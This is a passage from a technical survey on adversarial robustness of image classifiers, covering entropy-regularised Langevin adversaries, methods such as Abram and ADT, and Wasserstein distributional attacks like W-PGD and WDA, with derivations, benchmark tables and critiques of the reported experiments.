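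The standard robustness test has since moved in the same direction. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks on each image separately and needs no tuning. AutoAttack includes Square Attack but not DAA. In the paper's evaluation, the most robust defences were still variants of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and several defences with higher reported accuracies were weaker.

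The DAA experiments compare full interaction with no interaction, so they cannot separate the effects of the neighbours' gradients and the repulsion. A more direct test would run BLOB on 200 random starts of the same image instead of 200 different images. The particles would share a label and a box, and the repulsion would keep them from searching the same region twice. If this version did as well as the original with the same number of gradient computations, the other images in the minibatch would be unnecessary.

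## What changes when the adversary samples its perturbations at random?

A random adversary samples perturbations from a density that favours high loss, instead of searching for the single worst one. The average loss it causes can't exceed the loss from the best pointwise attack and is usually lower. But random sampling can move the search out of flat regions and across low-loss valleys where a gradient attack would get stuck, and training against this adversary exposes the model to a wider range of perturbations. The randomness appears as diffusion in the Wasserstein gradient flow.

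### Expected loss plus entropy

Take one input $x$ with label $y$. Write $\Phi(\xi)=\ell(h(x+\xi),y)$ for the loss after a perturbation $\xi$, and $B$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. An adversary who chooses a density $\rho$ on $B$ to maximise the expected loss alone would concentrate it at a worst perturbation. An entropy term makes concentration costly:

$$J(\rho)=\int_B\Phi\,\rho\,d\xi-\frac1\gamma\int_B\rho\log\rho\,d\xi.$$

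The number $\gamma>0$ is the inverse temperature, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the entropy less weight. To find the maximiser, define

$$\pi(\xi)=\frac{e^{\gamma\Phi(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_B e^{\gamma\Phi(\xi)}\,d\xi.$$

Substituting $\gamma\Phi=\log\pi+\log Z$ into the objective gives

$$J(\rho)=\frac1\gamma\big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when $\rho=\pi$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi$ is the only maximiser. In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) derive the same density from Bayes' theorem, using a uniform prior on $B$ and the likelihood $e^{\gamma\Phi}$. They concede that this likelihood does not correspond to a particular noise model.

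If the adversary chooses from a finite list, the same calculation gives softmax weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds entropy in this way to smooth an attacker's choice among wrong labels.

### Diffusion in the flow, noise in the particles

The first variation of $J$ is $\Phi-\frac1\gamma(\log\rho+1)$, so steepest ascent in $W_2$ has the velocity

$$v=\nabla\Phi-\frac1\gamma\nabla\log\rho.$$

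Since $\rho\nabla\log\rho=\nabla\rho$, the continuity equation becomes the Fokker–Planck equation

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\mathrm{div}(\rho\nabla\Phi)=\frac1\gamma\Delta\rho,$$

with no mass crossing the boundary of $B$. The diffusion term on the right spreads the mass out, whereas the energy stated for DAA ran diffusion backwards.

DAA needed a kernel to handle the density term with a finite set of particles. Random noise can take the kernel's place. Let each particle follow the Langevin equation

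$$d\xi_t=\nabla\Phi(\xi_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion and the boundary reflects the particle back into $B$. In discrete time, with independent standard normal vectors $w_k$, this is

$$\xi_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\Big(\xi_k+\tau\nabla\Phi(\xi_k)+\sqrt{2\tau/\gamma}\;w_k\Big).$$

Noise of variance $2\tau/\gamma$ changes the density by $\frac{\tau}{\gamma}\Delta\rho$ to first order, which is the diffusion term. The particles therefore reproduce the flow even though each one moves independently of the others. Because this is a $W_2$ flow, each step uses the gradient itself, not its sign.

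Training methods have used randomly sampled perturbations since at least 2020. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020), Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues trained on samples from a density that favours high-loss points near each training input. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) proposed a projected Langevin sampler for training, but noted that the distribution it samples may not be optimal for its problem.

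### From uniform noise to the worst point

Suppose the loss is $\Phi(\xi)=\xi$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, so the worst perturbation is 1. The adversary samples $\xi$ from a density proportional to $e^{\gamma\xi}$, and the expected loss is $\coth\gamma-1/\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Expected loss | Probability of landing between 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 63% |
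| 100 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |

As $\gamma$ tends to zero, the adversary adds uniform noise, which lands in that last stretch 5% of the time. As $\gamma$ grows, the density concentrates at the worst point, and the expected loss is about $1/\gamma$ below the maximum.

Images need a much larger $\gamma$. For a linear loss and a max-norm budget, the coordinates are independent, and each can reduce the expected loss by up to $1/\gamma$ from the maximum. An image with 3,072 coordinates therefore needs a $\gamma$ of about 31,000 to guarantee an expected loss within 0.1 of the maximum.

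Ding and colleagues state that $\pi$ tends to the uniform distribution over the worst perturbations when several are equally bad. For separate peaks, this is true only if the peaks are equally sharp. On a line, a peak's share of the mass is proportional to $1/\sqrt{|\Phi''|}$, so two equally high peaks with second derivatives $-1$ and $-4$ receive two thirds and one third. The expected loss still tends to the maximum.

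A large $\gamma$ also slows the search. In the earlier example, the loss has a peak of 1 at 0.1 and a peak of 3 at 0.4, and the flows got trapped at the lower peak. If the loss dips to 0.5 between them, the time a Langevin particle needs to cross from the lower peak to the higher one grows like $e^{0.5\gamma}$. At $\gamma=10$ this factor is about 150, and the density is already $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times greater at the higher peak than at the lower one. At $\gamma=100$ the factor is $e^{50}$, so in practice the particle will never cross. Simulated annealing therefore starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it gradually.

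### Abram, a particle system for training

Ding and colleagues train a model with parameters $\theta$ to minimise the expected loss under this adversary, $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\Phi(\xi,\theta)]$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\Phi]+\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\Phi,\nabla_\theta\Phi).$$

The covariance appears because a change in $\theta$ also changes where the adversary samples. If the defender minimised the adversary's full objective, including the entropy, the covariance would vanish, because the gradient of $\frac1\gamma\log Z$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\Phi]$.

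Their method, Abram (adversarial Bayesian particle sampler), runs the attack and the training at the same time. For one input and $N$ particles, with $\bar\Phi$ the average loss over the particles, its equations are

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[1+\gamma\big(\Phi(\xi^i_t,\theta_t)-\bar\Phi\big)\Big]\nabla_\theta\Phi(\xi^i_t,\theta_t),$$

$$d\xi^i_t=\gamma\nabla_\xi\Phi(\xi^i_t,\theta_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW^i_t,$$

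with reflection at the boundary. The second equation is the Langevin equation above on a different time scale. The square bracket combines the two parts of the gradient and gives more weight to perturbations with a high loss. A perturbation whose loss is more than $1/\gamma$ below the average gets a negative weight, so the update tends to raise its loss.

The first convergence theorem shows that as the number of particles $N$ grows, Abram approaches a McKean–Vlasov process, in which the parameters depend on the whole distribution of a random particle instead of a finite sample. For $\gamma=1$, a budget below 1 and Lipschitz gradients, the expected squared error over a fixed time is at most a constant times $N^{-1/2}$ in fewer than four dimensions and $N^{-2/d}$ in $d>4$ dimensions. For perturbations of 784 pixels, going from one particle to 128 lowers $N^{-2/d}$ by about 1.2%.

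The second theorem states that the McKean–Vlasov process converges exponentially fast to the minimiser of $F$ and its adversarial distribution. It needs three further assumptions:

- The training dynamics must be strongly monotone in $\theta$, which implies that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters. Ding and colleagues call this unrealistic for deep learning.
- The loss must have zero slope across the boundary of $B$. A linear loss violates this, as does any loss that is still rising where the budget runs out, which is where sign-gradient attacks often end.
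- The parameter update must depend only weakly on the adversary's distribution.

Their example is a quadratic loss with a small budget and bounded parameters. To meet the boundary condition, they double the radius of the ball and flatten the loss near its edge.

### What the Abram experiments tested

The experiments compare Abram with adversarial training on FGSM examples. Abram's original version uses 128 particles for one image at a time. The mini-batch version uses 128 images with one particle each and computes the covariance across images, so the covariance mixes differences between perturbations with differences between images. Each particle also carries over from one batch to the next, where it perturbs a different image.

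The results come from the 2024 preprint of *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*. The table gives accuracy in per cent for test budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Wasserstein attack is the kind that moves brightness within an image.

| Test | MNIST, Abram | MNIST, mini-batch Abram | MNIST, FGSM training | CIFAR-10, mini-batch Abram | CIFAR-10, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
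| No attack | 92.41 | 99.28 | 99.44 | 65.35 | 55.61 |
| PGD | 78.24 | 95.86 | 98.85 | 11.22 | 43.65 |
| Wasserstein attack | 86.27 | 96.51 | 96.97 | 58.04 | 55.30 |
| One Bayesian sample | 92.43 | 99.29 | 99.44 | 62.52 | 55.83 |
| Mean of Bayesian samples | 92.42 | 99.28 | 99.44 | 63.72 | 55.81 |

The table omits the Carlini–Wagner attack because the preprint lists the same score for FGSM training on both datasets, 62.60%. On CIFAR-10, this score is higher than the FGSM-trained model's accuracy without any attack.

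Abram leads under the Bayesian attacks on CIFAR-10 because it is more accurate on unperturbed images. The sample attack lowers its accuracy by 2.8 points but does not lower the FGSM-trained model's accuracy.

The step size probably explains why Abram did so badly against PGD. Its CIFAR-10 training used $\gamma=1$, with the budget and step size both set to 16/255, or 0.063. The noise in each step then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.063}\approx0.35$, more than five times the budget. After clipping, most pixels end up at a random edge of their permitted range, almost regardless of the gradient. The model in effect trained on random noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about the adversary in the theory.

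The pseudocode also scales the noise by $1/\gamma$, where the Langevin equation requires $1/\sqrt\gamma$. The two agree at $\gamma=1$, but the MNIST test attacks use $\gamma=1000$, at which the algorithm would sample with an inverse temperature of one million if it ran for long enough. For the CIFAR-10 attacks, the preprint gives $\gamma=0.001$ and the published version gives 1000.

### A soft limit on distance

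Langevin sampling also works when a penalty replaces the hard budget. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studies DRO with the Sinkhorn discrepancy, a transport cost with an entropy term. Write $\kappa$ for the weight of the entropy and $\lambda$ for the transport penalty. Each perturbed input $z$ then follows

$$dz_t=\Big(\frac1\lambda\nabla\ell(z_t)-(z_t-x)\Big)dt+\sqrt{2\kappa}\;dW_t.$$

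With $\kappa=0$, this is the penalised flow that ties each particle to its starting point, up to a change of time scale. For a linear loss with gradient $g$, the samples follow a normal distribution with mean $x+g/\lambda$ and variance $\kappa$ in each coordinate. The mean is the best penalised attack, and the Gaussian noise around it does not change the expected loss.

Wang assumes a log-Sobolev inequality instead of strong concavity, which requires a high $\lambda$. Under this inequality, the sampler's distribution converges exponentially to its target. The target can have several peaks, but convergence can be extremely slow when deep valleys separate them. Wang's formula for the training gradient is correct for the full penalised objective, but the paper presents it as the gradient of the expected loss alone, which would need a covariance term like Abram's.

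### Learning a distribution for each input

Adversarial Distributional Training (ADT), by Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, also maximises expected loss plus entropy. Its entropy weight of 0.01 corresponds to $\gamma=100$. But instead of sampling from $\pi$, ADT fits a simpler distribution to each input:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(u),\qquad u\sim N\big(m,\mathrm{diag}(s^2)\big).$$

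The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel within the budget. For each image, the attacker improves the means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ with seven gradient steps. Each step uses five random samples, so it takes about five times as much computation as a PGD step. Two faster versions train a generator network, one to produce $m$ and $s$ and the other to produce the perturbation itself. None of the three versions follows a Wasserstein flow, since the gradient steps act on the parameters of a distribution and not on its mass.

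Dong and colleagues distinguish ADT from DRO because ADT finds a distribution for each input rather than modeling a change in the data distribution. But the perturbed inputs together form a changed data distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

The learned perturbations were more varied than those of PGD. On 100 test images, the average Euclidean distance between perturbations of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starts. Two uniformly random perturbations within a budget of 8/255 would be about 1.42 apart, and two that change every pixel value by the full 8/255, up or down at random, would be about 2.46 apart.

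On CIFAR-10, the basic version of ADT raised accuracy under the worst of several attacks from 48.26% with PGD training to 50.56%, and left accuracy on unperturbed images almost unchanged. Against a better-tuned PGD baseline, the gain was smaller, from 54.20% to 55.01% under a 100-step PGD attack. Increasing entropy generally improved robustness up to a point, then reduced it.

### Choosing from a family of distributions

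Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give the attacker a family $\mathcal U(x)$ of distributions for each input. The attacker picks one, and chance then picks the perturbed input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in\mathcal U(x)}\Pr_{z\sim u}\big(h(z)\ne y\big)\Big].$$

The main example is randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds Gaussian noise to each input and classifies by majority vote. The attacker chooses the centre of the Gaussian but can't control the noise, so the randomness weakens the attack by design.

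If each family has at most $k$ distributions, the number of training inputs needed for a given accuracy grows only with $\log k$, although the learner must draw perturbations from every distribution. For an infinite family, the learner can train on a few representatives, but this adds an error equal to the largest total variation distance from any distribution in the family to its nearest representative. With smoothing, the Gaussian around the original input can be the only representative. The added error is about 4% if the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the attacker's Euclidean shift. A max-norm limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean shift of up to 1.74, so keeping the added error to about 4% would require noise with a standard deviation of 17 on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

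Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over enough random draws fixed in advance can replace fresh randomness at test time. In their CIFAR-10 test, 11 networks with fixed random filters reached 63.02% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.49% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters. The two models also differ in the number of trained networks, 11 versus one. Both were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is suspicious because AutoAttack should be the stronger test.

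| Method | What is random | What the method optimises | Wasserstein flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram | Langevin noise in each perturbation | Model parameters | Yes, in $W_2$, while the model is fixed |
| Sinkhorn DRO by sampling (Wang) | Langevin noise in each perturbed input | Model parameters | Yes, in $W_2$, while the model is fixed |
| ADT | A draw from a learned distribution | That distribution's parameters, then the model | No |
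| Distributional adversarial loss | A draw from the distribution the attacker picked | The attacker's pick and the classifier | No |

### When randomness helps

For an attacker who can retry, only the best sample matters. If one draw in 100 fools the classifier, 300 independent draws have about a 95% chance of at least one success, even though the average draw looks harmless. Noise can also start a search where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example with all the data at the minimum of $x^2/2$, a Langevin particle leaves the minimum immediately and is equally likely to move in either direction. If the attacker gets one attempt and already has a good gradient, noise only lowers the expected loss.

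The result of training depends on which perturbations the model will face. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train a model to classify inputs correctly with high probability under random noise. Their lower bound on this probability simplifies to Markov's inequality. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\log2$, so the probability of an error is at most the average cross-entropy under the noise divided by $\log2$.

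The method draws adversarial samples with Langevin steps and then gives high-loss samples less weight. According to its convergence theorem, the full correction cancels the adversary's effect and leaves the training gradient for plain Gaussian noise. The practical version weights each image by $e^{-\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the image's loss. With the suggested $\beta=0.001$, two images whose losses differ by 5 get weights only 0.5% apart, so the practical version is close to ordinary adversarial training on Langevin samples.

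On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained with this method had 80.62% accuracy under the strongest random noise, compared with 77.03% for PGD training, but its accuracy under PGD attacks was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%. The method helps if the perturbations come from a noisy sensor, but an attacker with access to gradients would succeed more often.

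## How much accuracy do neural networks lose under an average perturbation budget?

Networks trained to resist pointwise attacks lose roughly another 30 percentage points of accuracy when the same budget limits the root-mean-square perturbation across images ($W_2$) rather than the largest perturbation ($W_\infty$). Nine such networks for CIFAR-10 keep 43% to 74% accuracy under pointwise attacks with a budget of 8/255, but only 13% to 43% under the strongest $W_2$ attack tested, and a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

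DAA limited the perturbation of each image separately. The attacks below limit the average perturbation across all images, so they also allocate that budget among the images.

### The gradient sets each input's share

Bai and colleagues answer that question for small budgets. Suppose the attacker moves each input $x$ by a displacement $\Delta(x)$. To first order, the expected loss rises by $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\cdot\Delta]$. With $1/p+1/q=1$, the definition of the dual norm and Hölder's inequality give

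$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\cdot\Delta]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\ell\|_*\|\Delta\|\big]\le\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}}_{\Upsilon}\big(\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\|^p\big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon\Upsilon.$$

$\Upsilon$ is the sensitivity of the worst-case loss to the budget. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the largest expected loss within $W_p$ distance $\varepsilon$, then $V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon$ plus terms that shrink faster than $\varepsilon$. Bai and colleagues take this expansion from a general theorem on Wasserstein DRO for $p>1$.

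The attack follows from asking when the inequalities become equalities. Each displacement has to point in the steepest direction, and its length has to be proportional to $\|\nabla\ell\|_*^{q-1}$. Scaling the lengths to use the whole budget gives

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\left(\frac{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}h(\nabla\ell(x)),$$

where $h(g)$ is the vector of length one with $h(g)\cdot g=\|g\|_*$. For $p=\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so every input moves by $\varepsilon$. If the max norm measures perturbations, $h$ is the sign function and the attack is FGSM. For $p=2$ the distance is proportional to the gradient norm, and as $p$ approaches 1 the inputs with the largest gradients take nearly everything.

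The next table shows the formula's results for the three inputs from the logistic regression example, whose scores for the correct label are 0.7, 7 and $-7$. The budget is 0.1 in the max norm.

| Exponent $p$ | Move of the input with score 0.7 | Score 7 | Score $-7$ | Estimated rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ (FGSM) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.0001 | 0.164 | 0.36 |
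| 1.5 | 0.022 | below 0.0001 | 0.203 | 0.42 |

For $p=2$ and the Euclidean norm, the displacement is $\varepsilon\nabla\ell/\Upsilon$. This is one explicit step of the $W_2$ gradient flow, scaled so that it uses the whole budget.

### Several steps, and a loss that stops at the boundary

The multistep version, W-PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradients and $\Upsilon$ after each one. In the Euclidean case it follows the $W_2$ flow at constant $W_2$ speed until it reaches the budget. If the perturbed dataset is then at a distance $d>\varepsilon$ from the original, the attack multiplies every displacement by $\varepsilon/d$. The published pseudocode omits this condition and rescales after every step. Computing $d$ exactly would require solving an optimal transport problem over the whole test set, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing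 never underestimates the distance, so the attack stays within budget.

Training code processes one minibatch at a time, without information about how much of the budget goes to the rest of the dataset. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* therefore gives each minibatch a budget proportional to its root-mean-square gradient norm, which applies the $p=2$ rule to groups of images.

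In the logistic regression example, the attack with $p=2$, like the $W_2$ flow, spends most of its budget on the input that the model already gets wrong. Cross-entropy rewards this, and so does the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss common in robustness tests. For an image with label $y$ and logits $z$, whose sorted values are $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge\dots$,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

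The denominator in DLR makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the logits. DLR is negative for a correct prediction and positive for an error. Bai and colleagues replace the positive values with zero, which gives the rectified loss $\mathrm{ReDLR}=\min\{\mathrm{DLR},0\}$. With logits $(5,3,1)$, both losses are $-0.5$ if the first label is correct. If the second is correct, DLR is $0.5$ and ReDLR is 0. Once an image is misclassified, its gradient under ReDLR is zero, so the attack stops moving it.

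Changing the loss made a large difference on RobustBench, a public collection of trained networks and their accuracy under attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 networks. The pixel norm varies by row, and all attacks within a row have the same budget.

| Pixel norm and budget | AutoAttack, $W_\infty$ | W-PGD with cross-entropy, $W_2$ | W-PGD with DLR, $W_2$ | W-PGD with ReDLR, $W_2$ |
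|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

A $W_2$ adversary can do everything a pointwise adversary can with the same budget, so its best attack must leave accuracy at or below the values in the AutoAttack column. The 79% and 61% figures exceed this bound because the attack failed, so they don't measure the networks' robustness. With ReDLR, accuracy falls by an extra 12 points in the max norm and 14 in the Euclidean norm.

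Networks can rank differently under pointwise and $W_2$ attacks. Two networks with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture have 66.58% and 66.11% accuracy under pointwise attacks at 8/255, but 47.97% and 59.34% under W-PGD. Part of the gap under W-PGD could come from the attack working better on one network than on the other.

### Finding errors first, then dividing the budget

W-PGD determines both where to move each image and how much budget to give it in the same step. Le and colleagues separate the two in Wasserstein Distributional Attacks (WDA), a method they first posted in October 2025 and later revised. The figures here are from the revised version.

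The first stage collects candidate positions for each image, and any attack can supply them. Le and colleagues also designed their own search:

1. Choose the wrong labels with the highest logits (3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet).
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that raises its logit fastest relative to the correct one.
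3. At the first misclassified point, stop and bisect eight times between it and the last correctly classified point.
4. Keep the closest misclassified point found for any label.

In the max norm, step 2 is a sign-gradient attack without clipping. It follows the speed-limited flow for a logit difference and stops at the decision boundary, whereas PGD runs for a fixed number of steps.

The second stage holds the candidates fixed and solves the linear program that assigns mass to them. When the objective is the error rate, this program is the knapsack problem from the two-input example, with estimated distances instead of exact ones.

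The next table compares results on one ResNet-18 per dataset. All columns use the max norm on pixels, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network's dataset | No attack | AutoAttack, $W_\infty$ | W-PGD alone, $W_2$ | WDA with W-PGD, $W_2$ | WDA with its own search, $W_2$ | WDA with its own search, $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
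| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% | 2.03% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% | 1.30% |

On a single H100 GPU, WDA with its own search took 4 minutes on each CIFAR network and 10 on the ImageNet network. AutoAttack took 104 and 45 minutes on the CIFAR networks and 50 on the ImageNet network. Le and colleagues' W-PGD result on the CIFAR-10 network agrees with the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues reported.

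The full comparison covers 18 networks, with 10,000 test images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet. The baselines are W-PGD, the minimum-margin attack, and two versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes. Each baseline ran at budgets of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$ to supply candidates, with 12 bisection steps to bring misclassified points closer to the original images. The second stage then enforced the budget $\varepsilon$. These are the mean accuracies under $W_2$, with mean running times in minutes:

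| Search used in the first stage | CIFAR-10, 10 networks | CIFAR-100, 4 networks | ImageNet, 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDA's own search | 29.52% (21) | 9.08% (22) | 17.71% (48) |
| W-PGD | 33.63% (49) | 14.21% (44) | 25.06% (73) |
| Minimum margin | 36.91% (25) | 13.53% (19) | 24.49% (19) |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 40.41% (56) | 20.63% (45) | 28.26% (35) |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 43.40% (57) | 23.11% (45) | 30.71% (36) |

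The CIFAR-10 averages include one network without adversarial training, whose accuracy every attack reduced to 0%. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network under attack was a WideResNet-94-16. Its accuracy fell from 93.68% without an attack to 73.82% under the strongest pointwise attack in the comparison and 42.57% under WDA with a $W_2$ budget. With a $W_1$ budget, WDA's own search gave the lowest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 the minimum-margin attack gave a slightly lower mean, 2.43% against 2.80%.

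The large drops in accuracy come from moderate changes to many images, which addresses the objection that a $W_p$ attacker can simply replace a few. WDA's search takes at most 16 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, so it never moves an image by more than $4\varepsilon$, or 32/255 on CIFAR. Moving an image that far is well above the usual limit for an inconspicuous change, but far from replacing it.

### Where a flow wastes its budget

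W-PGD moves all the images at once, each as a single particle. When the budget runs out, some images have crossed the decision boundary, but others have moved only part of the way, which uses part of the budget without producing errors.

Suppose four images are $0.5\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$, $1.5\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. A $W_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ allows their squared displacements to add up to $4\varepsilon^2$. If a flow moves them $0.5\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $1.32\varepsilon$ towards the boundary, it uses the whole budget, but the classifier gets only the first two wrong. Moving the other two uses 69% of the budget without causing any errors. Leaving the fourth image in place would free enough budget to move the third across the boundary, raising the error rate from 50% to 75%. The remaining $0.5\varepsilon^2$ is enough to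 move 5.6% of the fourth image's mass across, which raises the error rate to 76.4%.

An unsplit particle can't make that last partial move, but splitting has little effect on a large test set. WDA lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 points more than W-PGD alone, so nearly all of that improvement must come from reallocating the budget, the extra candidates from the run at $4\varepsilon$, and the bisection steps. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three.

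Bisection alone lowered the mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points for the four baseline searches under $W_1$ and $W_2$. Under $W_\infty$ it made almost no difference, except for W-PGD, where the difference was 1 to 2 points. Under an average budget, an attack can use any distance it does not use on one image to perturb another, whereas a pointwise attack gains nothing by fooling the model with a smaller change than the limit allows.

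### Higher cross-entropy with fewer errors

Most methods in this area maximise or minimise a smooth loss as a proxy for the error rate. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about how badly this proxy can fail, even when the attacker solves the worst-case problem exactly.

In the first theorem, they ask which losses always rank two classifiers in the same order as the worst error rate, for every finite dataset and every positive budget. The only ones have the form

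$$\ell(h(x),y)=b_y+a\,\mathbf 1\{\text{error}\},\qquad a>0.$$

The offset $b_y$ is harmless because the attacker can't change the proportions of the labels. Cross-entropy fails because it depends on how confident a correct prediction is. Suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 99% of the data and 0.4 on the remaining 1%, which it misclassifies. Its average cross-entropy is 0.02. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 everywhere, so it makes no errors, but its average cross-entropy is 0.51. To extend such examples to a positive budget, the proof places the data points far apart and keeps each classifier's output constant in a wide region around each point, so that an attacker can change very little.

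The second theorem covers cross-entropy, DLR, the hinge loss and other losses that depend on the margin. For every positive budget, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one has perfect robust accuracy, the other has almost none, and the perfect one has the higher worst-case loss. The construction for finite $p$ puts all the data at one point. With two labels and a $W_2$ budget, the classifiers could be these:

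- The robust classifier gives the correct label a logit only 0.01 higher than the other label, everywhere. No attack fools it, and its cross-entropy is always 0.688.
- The fragile classifier is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one point, at a distance of $1.005\varepsilon$ from the data, where the two logits tie. A tie counts as an error.

The attacker can move 99% of the mass to the tie within the budget, so the fragile classifier's robust accuracy is 1%. But the cross-entropy at a tie is only $\log2\approx0.693$, so the fragile classifier's worst-case cross-entropy is about $0.99\times0.693=0.686$, just below that of the robust classifier. With ten labels the difference can be much larger. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and every other label slightly less never makes an error, but its cross-entropy is 2.21.

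These classifiers are artificial, and the theorem doesn't predict how often trained networks behave this way. Le and colleagues looked for examples by comparing a robust ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks. On the full test set, at least one of the eight had both higher accuracy under WDA and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18, for $p=1$, 2 and $\infty$. Both values come from a finite list of candidates, so the true worst cases could be ordered differently.

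They also found a more extreme case for each of the eight pairs by using a single, carefully chosen test image as the whole dataset. One network misclassifies the image but has the lower cross-entropy, while the other classifies the image and all its candidate perturbations correctly. For both networks, the unmodified image already has the highest cross-entropy of all the candidates, so the best attack on cross-entropy leaves it unchanged. These cases therefore show that the two measures can disagree on real networks, but the disagreement exists before any attack.

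The theorems compare classifiers, but the same mismatch can mislead an attack on a single classifier. Suppose an image has two reachable perturbations. At the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and each of nine wrong labels about 0.08. At the second, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50. The cross-entropy is 1.20 at the first and 0.80 at the second, but the network misclassifies the image only at the second. A flow that raises cross-entropy as far as possible would choose the first. For this reason, WDA may use a smooth loss to find candidates but counts errors when it divides the budget.

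### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, try another way to reduce the budget wasted on misclassified inputs. They start from the worst expected loss under a $W_1$ budget and restrict the attacker to one destination per input. This restriction can't raise the optimum, because each allowed choice of destinations gives a distribution that the original problem also permits.

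An attacker can repeatedly replace the loss with its linear approximation, which makes each step a linear program. With cross-entropy, the solution again favours inputs that the model already gets badly wrong, so Bertolace and colleagues add an entropy penalty. They treat each image as a distribution of brightness over pixels and represent its perturbation as a matrix of how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other. The penalty favours matrices that spread brightness out. The algorithm rescales each matrix's rows so that their sums match the original image, while the loss gradient determines the columns and hence the new image. A single multiplier, shared by all images, enforces the average budget.

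In a two-dimensional example with 1,000 points, the method moved points near the boundary just across it, whereas the version without a penalty pushed misclassified points to extreme positions. The penalty discourages extreme moves in general. It has the same form for correct and incorrect predictions and no term that rewards a new error, so it is a less direct remedy than ReDLR or WDA's second stage.

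The convergence theorem assumes the loss is convex in the input, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy. In that case, the limit of any convergent subsequence satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the penalised problem. The MNIST experiments also use linear classifiers, which separate 0s from 1s and 3s from 8s. At the same average absolute change per image, Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, especially when the changes were small.

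That comparison favors Partial Sinkhorn. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount because its budget limits the largest change, but the experiment measures perturbation size by the sum of the changes. Under that measure, an attacker does better by concentrating on the pixels with the largest weights. Much of the advantage could therefore come from choosing pixels within an image rather than from dividing the budget among images. Bertolace and colleagues don't compare their method with W-PGD or WDA, and they don't test a deep network.

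### What a computed attack leaves open

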